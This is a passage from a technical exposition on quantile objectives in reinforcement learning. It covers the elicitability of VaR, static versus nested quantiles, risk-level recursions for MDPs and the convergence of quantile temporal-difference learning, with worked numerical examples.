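Hau and colleagues cite an example from Bellini and Bignozzi's *On elicitable risk measures* (2015) for the statement that VaR is not elicitable unless the random variable is continuous, which they say means that the lower and upper quantiles are equal. The examples above show that these conditions differ, and the exact one is that the two quantiles are equal. In Hau and colleagues' own setting, every return takes finitely many values, yet VaR is the only minimiser of the quantile loss at all but finitely many levels. If continuity were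 necessary, minimising the loss would never identify VaR there.

Elicitability also depends on the class of distributions, not on a single random variable. If every distribution in the class has a unique $\alpha$-quantile and a finite mean, the quantile loss is strictly consistent for VaR. On a broader class, there may be no strictly consistent loss. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2019) proves that no such loss exists for any class that is closed under mixing and contains all distributions with finitely many values. The result covers every rule for picking one number from the set of quantiles, including the lower end, the upper end and the midpoint.

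The proof for VaR needs only two outcomes. Let $X$ be 0 with probability $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise. Every number from 0 to 1 is an $\alpha$-quantile, and VaR is 1. Now replace the outcome by 0 with some small probability $\lambda$. The outcome is then 0 with probability $\alpha + \lambda(1-\alpha)$, which is more than $\alpha$, so VaR drops to 0 however small $\lambda$ is. Suppose that $S$ were strictly consistent for VaR, and let

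$$D(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[S(0,X)] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[S(1,X)]$$

be the difference between the expected scores of the estimates 0 and 1. Then $D(\lambda)$ would have to be negative for every $\lambda > 0$ and positive at $\lambda = 0$. But expected scores are averages over the distribution, so $D$ is a straight line in $\lambda$ and cannot jump. No such $S$ exists. The same argument rules out any other rule that picks a number above 0, and for the rule that picks 0 it is enough to replace the outcome by 1 instead. The argument requires finite expected scores but does not require $S$ to be smooth or even continuous.

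VaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is not elicitable even on the class of all continuous distributions. Take the distribution spread over $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$, whose VaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 2. Mixing in any positive amount of the uniform distribution on $[0.5, 1.5]$, however small, makes 1 the only median, and the straight-line argument applies again.

Asking for the whole set of quantiles and reading off its upper end does not work either. Fissler and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a set-valued quantity can have a strictly consistent score for reporting one correct value or for reporting the entire set, but not both. Quantiles have the first kind of score, so no loss leads an agent to both endpoints.

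Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, follows the usual loose wording and calls VaR "essentially a quantile and as such elicitable". Wang and Ziegel (2015), in *Elicitable distortion risk measures*, concede that strictly speaking neither end of the quantile interval is elicitable on distributions with finitely many values. They don't expect problems in practice, because a distribution whose density is positive throughout its range has unique quantiles. That is a fair defence for the daily profit of a large portfolio, but a weaker one for a decision problem with a handful of states, where the return has no density.

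### Small shifts of probability

Even a unique quantile can be unstable if there is a gap next to it. In the earlier example, a buyer offers 11 but may be a fraud who costs the seller 1,000. The 5% quantile of accepting is 11 if the probability of fraud is 0.049, but −1,000 if it is 0.051. Both quantiles are unique, but a seller would need a great many past sales to tell the two probabilities apart.

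With a continuous distribution, the density takes the place of the gap. Suppose the outcome falls in $[0,1]$ with probability 0.495, in $[1,2]$ with probability 0.01 and in $[2,3]$ with probability 0.495, spread evenly within each interval. The unique median is 1.5. Moving probability 0.004 from the top interval to the bottom one lowers the median to 1.1. In general, moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from one side of the quantile $q$ to the other shifts the quantile by about $\varepsilon / f(q)$, where $f$ is the density. If the density were 0.495 instead of 0.01, moving 0.004 would shift the quantile by only about 0.008.

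VaR's reputation for robustness is therefore only partly deserved. VaR is insensitive to the size of extreme outcomes, but it can be very sensitive to their probability. Burzoni, Peri and Ruffo (2016), in *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk*, restate a theorem by Cont and colleagues about VaR estimated directly from past data. If a distribution's lower and upper quantiles are equal, a small enough change in the distribution causes only a small change in the behaviour of the estimate. The theorem does not specify how small the change must be. For the seller facing a fraud probability of 0.049, the limit is about 0.001.

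### Sampling error

The density at the quantile also determines how precisely an agent can estimate it from data. For $n$ independent samples, let $\hat F(y)$ be the fraction at or below $y$. The sample quantile $\hat q$ is the point where $\hat F$ reaches $\alpha$. At the true quantile $q$, the fraction $\hat F(q)$ averages $n$ yes-or-no outcomes that are each "yes" with probability $\alpha$, so it has mean $\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n$. Near $q$, $\hat F$ climbs at a rate of about $f(q)$, so a vertical error in $\hat F$ becomes a horizontal error that is $1/f(q)$ times as large:

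$$\hat q - q \approx \frac{\alpha - \hat F(q)}{f(q)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat q) \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n\, f(q)^2}.$$

This is the standard large-sample formula, and it holds when $f$ is continuous and positive at $q$.

For 1,000 samples from a standard normal distribution, the 5% quantile is −1.645 and the density there is 0.103, so the variance of the sample quantile is $0.0475 / (1000 \times 0.103^2) \approx 0.0045$ and its standard error is 0.067. The sample mean has a standard error of 0.032, so estimating the 5% quantile as precisely as the mean would take about 4.5 times as many samples. At the 1% quantile, the density is 0.027 and the standard error rises to 0.118, because the squared density falls faster towards the tail than $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ does.

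In the example with a thin middle interval, the density at the median is 0.01. Estimating the median as precisely as with a density of 0.495 takes about 2,450 times as many samples. With only 1,000 samples, the formula gives a standard error of 1.6, which is larger than the interval's width, so the approximation is not valid here. At that sample size, the sample median falls outside $[1,2]$ about three times in four.

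If the interval is completely empty, the density there is zero and no amount of data is enough. For an odd number of samples from the distribution on $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$, the sample median is equally likely to be below 1 or above 2. A larger sample brings it closer to 1 or to 2, but the two outcomes remain equally likely.

At a jump, by contrast, the sample quantile is usually exactly right. In the three-point example at $\alpha = 0.25$, 1,000 samples give the wrong answer only if the outcome 0 occurs at least 250 times instead of the expected 200, which has a probability below 1 in 10,000. Quantiles of a discrete distribution are therefore easy to learn at most levels but impossible to determine at a few.

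### Returns in finite decision problems

Suppose an MDP has finitely many states and actions, a finite horizon, and rewards that depend only on the transition. Then only finitely many sequences of states and actions are possible, so the return takes finitely many values under any policy. If it takes $m$ different values, $F$ is a step function with $m - 1$ flat stretches at levels strictly between 0 and 1. The quantile is ambiguous at those $m - 1$ levels and unique at all others.

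A level chosen at random would almost surely have a unique quantile, but people tend to choose round numbers, and some of these are ambiguous. For the seller's last offer, the ambiguous levels are 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 0.96. These include 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, but not 5%. In a problem whose outcome depends on one fair coin flip, the median is ambiguous.

With an infinite horizon, the return can be continuous even if each reward is not, but its quantiles may still not be unique. Let the reward at each step be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the return is uniform on $[0,2]$ and every quantile is unique. With $\gamma = 1/3$, no single return has positive probability, but the median is not unique. If the first reward is 0, the later ones add at most $1/3 + 1/9 + \cdots = 1/2$, and if the first reward is 1, the return is at least 1. Every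 number from 1/2 to 1 is therefore a median. Each later reward creates smaller gaps in the same way, so the quantile is not unique at infinitely many levels.

Learning algorithms can also create flat stretches in a distribution function. The algorithm of Hau and colleagues stores $J$ values for each state and action, at the levels $0, 1/J, 2/J$ and so on, and treats them as equally likely when it forms a bootstrapped target. Suppose $J = 4$, the next state is certain, and the possible targets are 2, 3, 7 and 9. Their distribution function is flat at heights 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the algorithm needs a quantile at each of these levels. At level 1/2, every number from 3 to 7 is a quantile. Hau and colleagues warn that an iterative algorithm may oscillate between such solutions, and they replace the quantile loss with a smooth one that has a single minimiser.

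Rowland and colleagues analyse an algorithm that uses the midpoints 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 instead. With the same four targets, each midpoint falls inside a jump, so the quantiles are unique (2, 3, 7 and 9). But with two equally likely next states that have four values each, the flat stretches can lie at any multiple of 1/8, including the midpoints. So the choice of levels alone cannot guarantee a unique quantile, and their convergence proof allows for a set of fixed points.

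## A Bellman recursion for the quantile of the whole return

To learn a quantile of the return from single transitions, an agent needs a bootstrapped target with the same quantile as the whole return. Replacing each mean in the Bellman equation with a quantile gives the nested quantile, which usually differs from the quantile of the whole return.

### The quantile of a mixture

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. From A, the return is 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8. From B, it is 4 with probability 0.6 and 12 with probability 0.4. Let $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.15$.

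The return is 0, 4, 10 or 12 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. It is below 4 with probability 0.1 and at most 4 with probability 0.4, so the static 15% quantile is 4. The 15% quantile is 0 for A and 4 for B. Averaging the two, as the recursion for the mean does, gives 2, which isn't a possible return. Taking the 15% quantile of these two equally likely values gives the nested quantile, which is 0.

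The static quantile can't be computed from 0 and 4 alone, however they are combined. If A instead paid 0 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.6, its 15% quantile would still be 0 and B's would still be 4, but the return would be 0 with probability 0.2, so the static quantile would drop to 0. To find the static quantile, the agent has to know how likely A is to pay less than 4, and A's 15% quantile doesn't give that probability.

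The nested quantile is more pessimistic than the static one in this example, but it can also be more optimistic. At $\alpha = 0.65$, the quantiles of A and B are 10 and 12, the nested quantile is 12, and the static one is 10. The error can grow with the number of steps. Suppose there are ten independent rewards, each 0 with probability 0.06 and 1 otherwise. The 5% quantile of each is 0, so the nested 5% quantile of the total is 0, even though the probability of that total is below one in a trillion. The static 5% quantile is 8. If the probability of a 0 is 0.04, the nested quantile is 10, but the total is less than 10 about one time in three.

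### Why the best policy may depend on history

Suppose a coin flip gives an agent a reward of 0 or 10. Either way, the agent then reaches state C, where it can take a certain reward of 4 or a gamble that gives 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its objective is to maximize the 30% quantile of the total reward.

If the agent always takes the sure 4 in C, the total is 4 or 14 with equal probability, and the 30% quantile is 4. If it always gambles, the total is 0, 10, 14 or 24 with equal probability, and the 30% quantile is 10. Choosing at random in C is no better, because the total is below 14 half the time whatever the probability of gambling. But an agent that remembers the coin flip can take the sure 4 after winning 10 and gamble after winning nothing. Its total is then 14 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so the 30% quantile is 14. The best action in C therefore depends on the result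 of the coin flip.

An agent that maximises the mean would gamble in both cases, because the gamble is worth 7 on average.

*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) shows that the agent can summarise the relevant history in one number, a risk level that it tracks alongside the state. The level falls after good rewards, so the agent plays more safely, and rises after bad ones, so it takes more risk. In the example, the level in C is 0 after winning 10 and 0.5 after winning nothing. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues note that the best policy is generally not Markovian in the state alone, but is Markovian once the state includes the level.

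Many algorithms have the agent carry its accumulated reward instead. Hau and colleagues (2023) point out that this makes the state continuous even in a finite problem, which researchers have considered inefficient in practice. The risk level is also continuous, but it always lies between 0 and 1.

The values to compute are therefore $q(s,\alpha,a)$, the highest $\alpha$-quantile of the return that any policy can reach after taking action $a$ in state $s$. (With a finite horizon, the state includes the number of decisions left, and $q$ is zero when none remain.)

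### Dividing the risk level among the next states

A target $z$ is within reach at level $\alpha$ if the return falls below it with probability at most $\alpha$. That probability is an average over the next states of the probability of falling short from each. So $\alpha$ works like a budget. The agent assigns each next state $s'$ a level $\alpha_{s'}$, the chance of failure it will tolerate there, and the average of these levels must not exceed $\alpha$. Once the levels are fixed, the highest target that every next state can meet is the smallest of their quantiles. This gives the recursion

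$$q(s,\alpha,a) = \max_{(\alpha_{s'})} \; \min_{s'} \Big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',\alpha_{s'},a') \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s'} p(s,a,s')\,\alpha_{s'} \le \alpha,$$

where each $\alpha_{s'}$ is between 0 and 1. The agent may give a next state the level 1, which means tolerating certain failure there. The minimum then ignores that state, since VaR at level 1 is infinite.

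In the two-state example, the best division gives A the level 0.2 and B the level 0. At level 0.2 the VaR of A is 10, because the return from A is below 10 with probability exactly 0.2. At level 0 the VaR of B is 4, its worst outcome. The smaller of the two is 4, and the average level is 0.1, which is within the limit of 0.15. The next possible target is 10, which needs levels of 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. These average 0.4, which exceeds the limit.

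Li and colleagues find the best division with a greedy procedure. It starts every next state at level 0 and keeps raising the level of the state with the lowest value until the budget runs out. In the example, A starts with value 0 and B with value 4. Raising A to level 0.2 uses 0.1 of the budget and increases its value to 10. B is then the lowest, and raising it to level 0.6 increases its value to 12 and brings the total budget used to 0.4. A is now the lowest again, and raising it to level 1 brings the total to 0.8 and leaves only B to consider. These steps give the whole quantile function of the return, which is 0 below level 0.1, then 4 up to 0.4, 10 up to 0.8, and 12 after that.

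A single pass backwards through the problem gives the best value for every quantile level. Li and colleagues suggest comparing these values with the quantiles of the policy that maximises the mean. If the best values are barely higher, a risk-sensitive objective is probably not worth the trouble. For an infinite horizon with $\gamma < 1$, they prove that applying the recursion repeatedly converges to the optimal values, with the error shrinking by a factor of $\gamma$ each time.

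The original recursion needed a correction because Li and colleagues defined their objective as the lower quantile but used the weak inequality $\le \alpha$ in the constraint. Suppose two equally likely next states pay 0 and 1 for certain, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent can give level 1 to the state that pays 0 and level 0 to the other, since the average level is then exactly 0.5. The recursion then gives 1, but the lower median is 0. Hau and colleagues show in the 2023 paper that the weak inequality is correct for the upper quantile, which is VaR, and that the lower quantile needs a strict one.

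They also explain why the recursion can find the best policy as well as evaluate a given one. Its outer operation is a maximum over levels, which can be swapped with a maximum over policies. The corresponding formula for CVaR has a minimum over levels, and swapping a minimum with a maximum can change the value.

The constraint is an obstacle for a learning agent because it contains the transition probabilities, and the minimum runs over every possible next state. The agent sees only one next state in each sampled transition, so it can neither check the constraint nor tell which next state attains the minimum. It could estimate the probabilities by counting transitions, but then it would be learning a model of the environment.

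### Drawing the next level at random

The recursion that Hau and colleagues use for Q-learning avoids the division altogether:

$$q(s,\alpha,a) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\, r(s,a,S') + \gamma \max_{a'} q(S',u,a') \Big], \qquad u \text{ uniform on } [0,1].$$

The VaR is taken over both the random next state $S'$ and $u$, a random number drawn independently of $S'$. Nested VaR has the same form, except that the agent evaluates the next state at the fixed level $\alpha$ every time. Replacing that fixed level with a random one is enough to recover the static quantile.

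The recursion works because of a fact about functions of a uniform random number. If $f$ is nondecreasing and right-continuous and $0 \le \alpha < 1$, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[f(u)] = f(\alpha).$$

The proof has two halves, and both use the definition of VaR as the highest $z$ with $P(f(u) < z) \le \alpha$.

VaR is at least $f(\alpha)$. Because $f$ is nondecreasing, $f(u) < f(\alpha)$ is possible only if $u < \alpha$, and the probability that $u < \alpha$ is $\alpha$. So $P(f(u) < f(\alpha)) \le \alpha$, and the target $f(\alpha)$ qualifies.

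VaR is no higher than $f(\alpha)$. If $z > f(\alpha)$, then since $f$ is right-continuous, there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ with $f(\alpha + \varepsilon) < z$. Then $f(u) < z$ for every $u$ up to $\alpha + \varepsilon$, so $P(f(u) < z) \ge \alpha + \varepsilon > \alpha$ and $z$ does not qualify.

Without right-continuity the result can fail. If $f$ is 0 up to and including $\alpha$ and 1 above it, the VaR of $f(u)$ is 1, but $f(\alpha)$ is 0. Upper quantiles are always right-continuous in the level. Adding a constant, multiplying by $\gamma$ and taking the larger of two such functions all preserve right-continuity.

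Now let $f(u) = \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)$ for some random outcome $X$. By this result, $f(u)$ has the same VaR as $X$ at every level, and therefore the same distribution. Programmers use this fact to simulate random variables by drawing a uniform number and taking the quantile at that level. In a 2025 talk, *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, Delage gives the corresponding argument for a return that depends on the next state. Given $S'$, the random quantile has the distribution of the return from $S'$. Averaging over $S'$ then gives the distribution of the whole return. Drawing the level uniformly preserves the full distribution of the return from each next state, while a fixed level would keep only one quantile of it.

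In the two-state example, the quantile function of A is 0 for $u$ below 0.2 and 10 from there on. For B it is 4 for $u$ below 0.6 and 12 from there on. Drawing the state and the level gives:

| Next state | Level drawn | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| B | below 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| A | 0.2 or more | 10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 or more | 12 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

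These are the probabilities of the original returns, and the 15% quantile is 4, as it should be.

An agent can sample the quantity inside the brackets without knowing any probabilities, by observing one transition, drawing one uniform number and looking up one value in its table. Because the recursion takes a single quantile of this quantity, a minimiser of the quantile loss can replace the VaR.

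### Why the maximum can go inside

The argument so far covers a fixed return from each next state. When decisions remain, $\max_{a'} q(s',u,a')$ is the best $u$-quantile available from $s'$, and the policy that achieves it may depend on $u$. In the coin-flip example, the best value in C is 4 for $u$ below 0.5, from the sure payment, and 14 otherwise, from the gamble. Adding the 0 or 10 from the coin flip gives a total of 4, 14 or 24 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

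No policy produces this distribution, because after winning nothing the agent can't get 4 half the time and 14 the other half. Yet the 30% quantile is 14, which is the right answer.

The reason is that a quantile depends on one target at a time. The best $u$-quantile from $s'$ reaches a target $z$ exactly when some policy misses $z$ with probability at most $u$. If $u$ is drawn uniformly, this quantile therefore falls short of $z$ with probability equal to the smallest chance of missing $z$ that any policy can achieve from $s'$. Averaging this probability over the next states, with the target adjusted for the reward and the discount, gives the smallest possible chance of missing the original target. The $\alpha$-quantile in the recursion is the highest target that some policy misses with probability at most $\alpha$. The agent needs a policy for that target only, so it does not matter that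 no single policy can combine the policies the recursion uses for different targets.

The same argument shows that the agent doesn't need to randomise its actions. For a fixed target, a randomised policy's chance of missing is an average of the chances under deterministic policies, so at least one deterministic policy is no more likely to miss.

### Updating the risk level

The random levels are only for computing values. When the agent acts, it needs a definite level in each state, and it can work this out from what it has just observed. Suppose it was in state $s$ at level $\alpha$, took the best action, received reward $r$ and reached $s'$. Its new level is the smallest one at which the target is still within reach:

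$$\alpha' = \min\Big\{ u \in [0,1] : \; r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u,a') \;\ge\; \max_{a} q(s,\alpha,a) \Big\}.$$

If even the best outcome from $s'$ is too low, the new level is 1.

In the two-state example the target is 4. If the agent reaches A, the value is 0 at level 0 and first reaches at least 4 at level 0.2, where it jumps to 10. If the agent reaches B, the value is already 4 at level 0. The new levels are therefore 0.2 and 0, as in the budget calculation, and their average of 0.1 is within 0.15. The remaining 0.05 is not enough to raise the target, because the next target needs 0.4.

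Averaged over the next states, the new levels never exceed the budget $\alpha$. The new level in $s'$ is the probability that a uniform $u$ falls short of the target there, so this average is the probability that the random quantity in the recursion is below its own $\alpha$-quantile. By the definition of VaR, that probability is at most $\alpha$. The agent therefore divides the risk validly without solving the allocation problem or knowing how likely the other next states were.

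In the coin-flip example, the target is 14. After winning 10, the agent needs 4 more, which it can get at level 0 by taking the sure payment. After winning nothing, it needs the full 14, which is possible only at level 0.5 or above, so it gambles. The two levels, 0 and 0.5, average 0.25, which is within the starting level of 0.3.

Delage writes the rule for costs, so the agent takes the largest level instead of the smallest, and he compares the remaining cost with the original target minus everything collected so far. The step-by-step version can raise the target along the way. In A, for example, level 0.2 supports a return of 10, so the agent can aim for 10 from then on. The original guarantee still holds, because a policy that misses 10 with probability at most 0.2 also misses 4 with probability at most 0.2.

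### The case for nested measures

The main argument for using the nested quantile, even though the static one has its own recursion, is time consistency. Suppose plans X and Y give the same reward today, and Y's value tomorrow will be at least as high as X's in every state. A time-consistent measure then values Y at least as highly as X today.

The static quantile violates this. Let X be the return in the two-state example, and let Y always equal 1 in A and 5 in B. The 15% quantile of Y is higher than that of X in both A (1 against 0) and B (5 against 4). Before the state is known, however, the 15% quantile is 1 for Y and 4 for X. An agent that keeps judging by the 15% quantile will prefer X today but want to switch to Y tomorrow, whichever state it reaches.

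Time consistency leaves little choice of risk measure. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate an earlier result that a time-consistent measure must be nested, with a one-step risk measure at every stage, if it has three properties: a stream of zeros has value zero, higher costs never reduce the risk, and a known cost today adds exactly that amount. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a similar result. When the one-step measures depend only on the current state, as Ruszczyński and Zhang assume, some optimal policy also depends only on the current state, so the agent does not need to keep track of a level.

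Li and colleagues reply that the usual definition doesn't suit quantiles, because a quantile objective is a family of measures and the agent moves between them as its level changes. They prove a weaker form of consistency. If Y is at least as good as X from every next state at every level, then it is at least as good today. Plan Y fails this condition in A, where the 0.2 quantile is 10 for X and still 1 for Y. The theorem is correct, but it does not remove the conflict for an agent that judges by the 15% quantile every day.

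### What inconsistency and nesting cost

The seller in the opening example has ten decisions and receives offers from 0 to 24. The chance that all ten offers are below 18 is $0.72^{10}$, or 3.7%, and the chance that all are below 19 is 6.4%. The best static 5% quantile is therefore 18, which the seller achieves by holding out for an offer of at least 18.

Suppose eight offers have been too low, and the ninth is 11. Under the plan, the seller refuses it, since only the last offer can still reach 18. The seller's level has risen from 0.05 to 0.72, which is the chance that the last offer is too low. But a seller who applies the 5% quantile afresh at this point accepts the 11, as in the original example.

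A nested seller never has this conflict. With one decision left, the 5% quantile of the offer is 1. With two left, the seller gets the larger of a new offer and 1, and the 5% quantile of that is also 1. The same holds at every earlier decision, so the nested value is 1 and the seller takes the first offer that isn't 0.

| Seller | Offers accepted | 5% quantile of the sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the static plan | 18 or more | 18 |
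| Maximises the static 5% quantile afresh at each offer | 17 or more at first, 13 or more with six decisions left, 1 or more with two left | 15 |
| Maximises the nested 5% quantile | Anything above 0 | 2 |

Using the nested measure keeps the seller from disagreeing with earlier plans, but here it costs the seller 16, while changing the plan halfway costs 3. The comparison may come out differently in other problems, and a nested measure is easier to defend when a new person takes over at each step or when nobody can be held to an old plan.

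The argument for static measures is that their values are easy to interpret. Li and colleagues describe a physician who chooses a drug regime for a cautious patient by maximising the 10% quantile of the total improvement in health. The physician can tell the patient that the improvement will be at least this large with 90% probability. The nested seller's value of 1 can't be interpreted this way, because the 5% quantile of the price this seller gets is 2.

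A static quantile can fail to distinguish good actions from bad ones late in the process. If the seller reaches the last decision with an offer of 11, the target of 18 is out of reach and the level is 1. Accepting 11 then counts as no better than walking away with nothing, because both miss the target. A sensible implementation needs a second rule to break such ties, and an obvious one is to choose the action with the higher mean.

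## Learning the quantiles of a fixed policy's return

When the agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, it has no actions to compare, so each state $s$ has a single return distribution to learn. The recursion with random levels still holds, without the maximum. The return from $s$ has the same distribution as the reward plus $\gamma$ times a quantile of the return from the next state, at a level drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

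An agent can't store a quantile for every level. Quantile temporal-difference learning keeps $m$ estimates $\theta_1(s), \dots, \theta_m(s)$ for each state, at the levels

$$\alpha_i = \frac{2i-1}{2m}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m,$$

and treats them as $m$ equally likely returns. Each estimate stands for a slice of the distribution with probability $1/m$, and its level is the middle of that slice. In 2018, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, showed why the middle is the best choice. The average distance from the outcomes in a slice to a single number is smallest at the median of the slice. With $m = 10$ the lowest level is 0.05, so the agent can read off a 5% quantile directly.

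### From full returns to bootstrapped targets

The simplest method waits until the end of an episode and observes the full return $G$ from $s$. For each $i$, the agent then applies the sampling rule with step size $\beta$:

$$\theta_i(s) \leftarrow \theta_i(s) + \beta\big(\alpha_i - \mathbf{1}\{G < \theta_i(s)\}\big).$$

To learn from a single transition instead, the agent replaces $G$ with $r + \gamma\theta_j(s')$, where $r$ is the observed reward, $s'$ is the next state and $j$ is an index drawn at random from 1 to $m$. The random index plays the part of the random level. Averaging over all $m$ values of $j$ leaves the expected update unchanged and removes some of its noise, which gives the usual form of the algorithm:

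$$\theta_i(s) \leftarrow \theta_i(s) + \beta\Big(\alpha_i - \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m \mathbf{1}\{r + \gamma\theta_j(s') < \theta_i(s)\}\Big).$$

The sum is the number of the $m$ targets that are below the current estimate. The estimate rises if their share is smaller than $\alpha_i$ and falls if it is larger.

Suppose $m = 2$, so the levels are 0.25 and 0.75, and the current estimates are 3 and 6. The agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with estimates 2 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the targets are $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$. The step size is 0.4.

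| Level | Old estimate | Share of targets below it | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1/2 | 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1/2 | 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.1 | 6.1 |

The second target equals the second estimate, and the strict inequality means that it does not count as below.

The agent must estimate quantiles at several levels even if we need only one, because with a single level it would learn the nested quantile instead of the static one.

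### A sample gradient without a fixed loss

If we hold the next states' estimates fixed, the targets come from a fixed distribution, so the average update is $-\beta$ times the left slope of the expected quantile loss, as it was for the sampling rule. One transition therefore gives an unbiased sample of the gradient, or of a subgradient where the loss has a corner.

Other ways of fitting a distribution lack this property. Dabney and colleagues wanted to minimise the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest version is the average gap between two quantile functions over all levels, but they proved that minimising this distance to a sample can give the wrong answer on average. For a single observed outcome $x$, the distance to the estimates is the average of $|x - \theta_i|$. This treats every estimate alike, so a learner that minimised it one outcome at a time would move all $m$ estimates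 to the median. The quantile loss avoids this by giving each estimate its own level.

Once the next states' estimates also change, the algorithm no longer performs gradient descent on a fixed loss. Suppose state A always leads to state B, and B ends the episode with a random reward. The update for A depends on B's estimates, but the update for B does not depend on A's. If both updates were partial derivatives of one smooth function, each would have to depend on the other state's estimates in the same way, because mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. No such function exists, so the standard convergence theorems for stochastic gradient descent don't apply.

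### Where the estimates settle

Rowland and colleagues begin their convergence analysis with a version of the algorithm that uses the true transition probabilities. In each round, it sets every $\theta_i(s)$ to the exact $\alpha_i$-quantile of the targets. If that quantile is not unique, a rule has to pick a point between the lower and upper quantiles, such as the lower end or the midpoint.

Under any such rule, if two sets of estimates differ by at most $d$ before a round, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after it, because the targets differ by at most $\gamma d$ and taking quantiles by the same rule can't increase the difference. Each rule therefore has exactly one fixed point, which can differ between rules.

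One example has two states. The first gives a reward of 2 and the second a reward of −1, and each leads to either state with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent learns only a median for each state. Always taking the lower quantile gives the estimates 1 and −2, and always taking the upper quantile gives 4 and 1. A region of fixed points lies between these extremes. Inside it, the estimates follow a random walk, as a single estimate does where the expected loss is flat.

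From the first state, the return is uniform between 1 and 4, so its only median is 2.5. But replacing each next state's distribution with a single number makes the estimate ambiguous, so it can be anywhere between 1 and 4.

The theorem for the sampled algorithm makes the following assumptions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and $\gamma < 1$.
- Every reward distribution has a finite mean.
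- At each step, the algorithm updates every state, using an independent transition for each.
- The step sizes $\beta_k$ are nonnegative and add up to infinity, and $\beta_k \log k$ goes to zero.

Under these conditions, the distance from the estimates to the set of fixed points goes to zero with probability 1. The theorem does not guarantee that the estimates converge to a single point in the set.

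The usual assumptions for learning a mean include rewards with finite variance and step sizes whose squares have a finite sum. The quantile algorithm needs neither, because its updates never exceed $\beta_k$, however extreme the rewards are.

The proof approximates the noisy updates by a smooth motion in continuous time, where each estimate moves with velocity $\alpha_i - P(\text{target} < \theta_i(s))$. Suppose first that the reward distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing, so there is one fixed point. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, and suppose the worst estimate is 8 above its fixed-point value. Every other estimate is off by at most 8, so the targets and their $\alpha_i$-quantile are at most 4 too high. The worst estimate is therefore at least 4 above that quantile, so more than a share $\alpha_i$ of the targets lie below the estimate, and it moves down. The largest error therefore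 shrinks to zero.

With discrete rewards, an estimate's velocity can jump. An estimate just below a likely target may move up while one just above it moves down, and an ordinary differential equation then has no solution that stays at the target. Rowland and colleagues use a differential inclusion, which allows any velocity between the two one-sided values, including zero. They show that the distance to the nearest fixed point shrinks along every solution.

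Updating all states at once is convenient for a proof but unusual in practice. The paper sketches how to extend the result to an agent that updates one state at a time.

### How far the fixed points are from the truth

Even after convergence, the estimates are generally not the true quantiles, because each bootstrapped target uses an approximation of the next state's distribution. If all rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the average gap between the estimated and true quantile functions is at most

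$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)^2}$$

at every fixed point and in every state. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the range of possible returns, and the other from the accumulation of errors over repeated bootstrapping.

The bound can be loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m = 200$, it allows an average error of 25 for returns between 0 and 100. Rowland and colleagues prove a tighter bound for problems in which all randomness ends after $k$ steps, which multiplies this one by $1 - \gamma^k$. For $k = 10$, the allowed error falls from 25 to about 2.4.

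For a risk-sensitive agent, it matters more that the bound applies to the average error over levels. A single estimate contributes only $1/m$ of that average, so its error could be as large as $m$ times the bound, and this product does not shrink as $m$ grows. When $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, the product gives no useful limit on the error, because it is at least as large as the range of possible returns.

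Large errors do occur at individual quantile levels. In another two-state example with rewards of 2 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the learned distribution with two estimates per state puts half its probability on a return of 20. The agent would get this return only by receiving 2 at every step forever, which has probability zero. The error arises because the upper estimate becomes its own target, so its value is $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. With 100 estimates the fit is very close overall, but one estimate is still 20. If the signs of the rewards were reversed, the error would be at the bottom of the distribution, which a cautious agent relies on.

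With smooth rewards, this problem disappears as $m$ grows. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, bound the largest error over all quantile levels and show that this error vanishes in that limit under regularity conditions on the rewards.

### How fast the estimates converge

The 2024 theorem gives no rate. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, supply one for the largest error relative to the fixed point after $T$ updates of every state. Up to logarithmic factors, it depends on the step sizes as follows:

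| Step size at update $t$ | Error after $T$ updates |
|---|---|
| Constant $\beta$ | Falls geometrically to a level of order $\sqrt\beta$ |
| Proportional to $t^{-a}$, with $0 < a < 1$ | Order $T^{-a/2}$ |
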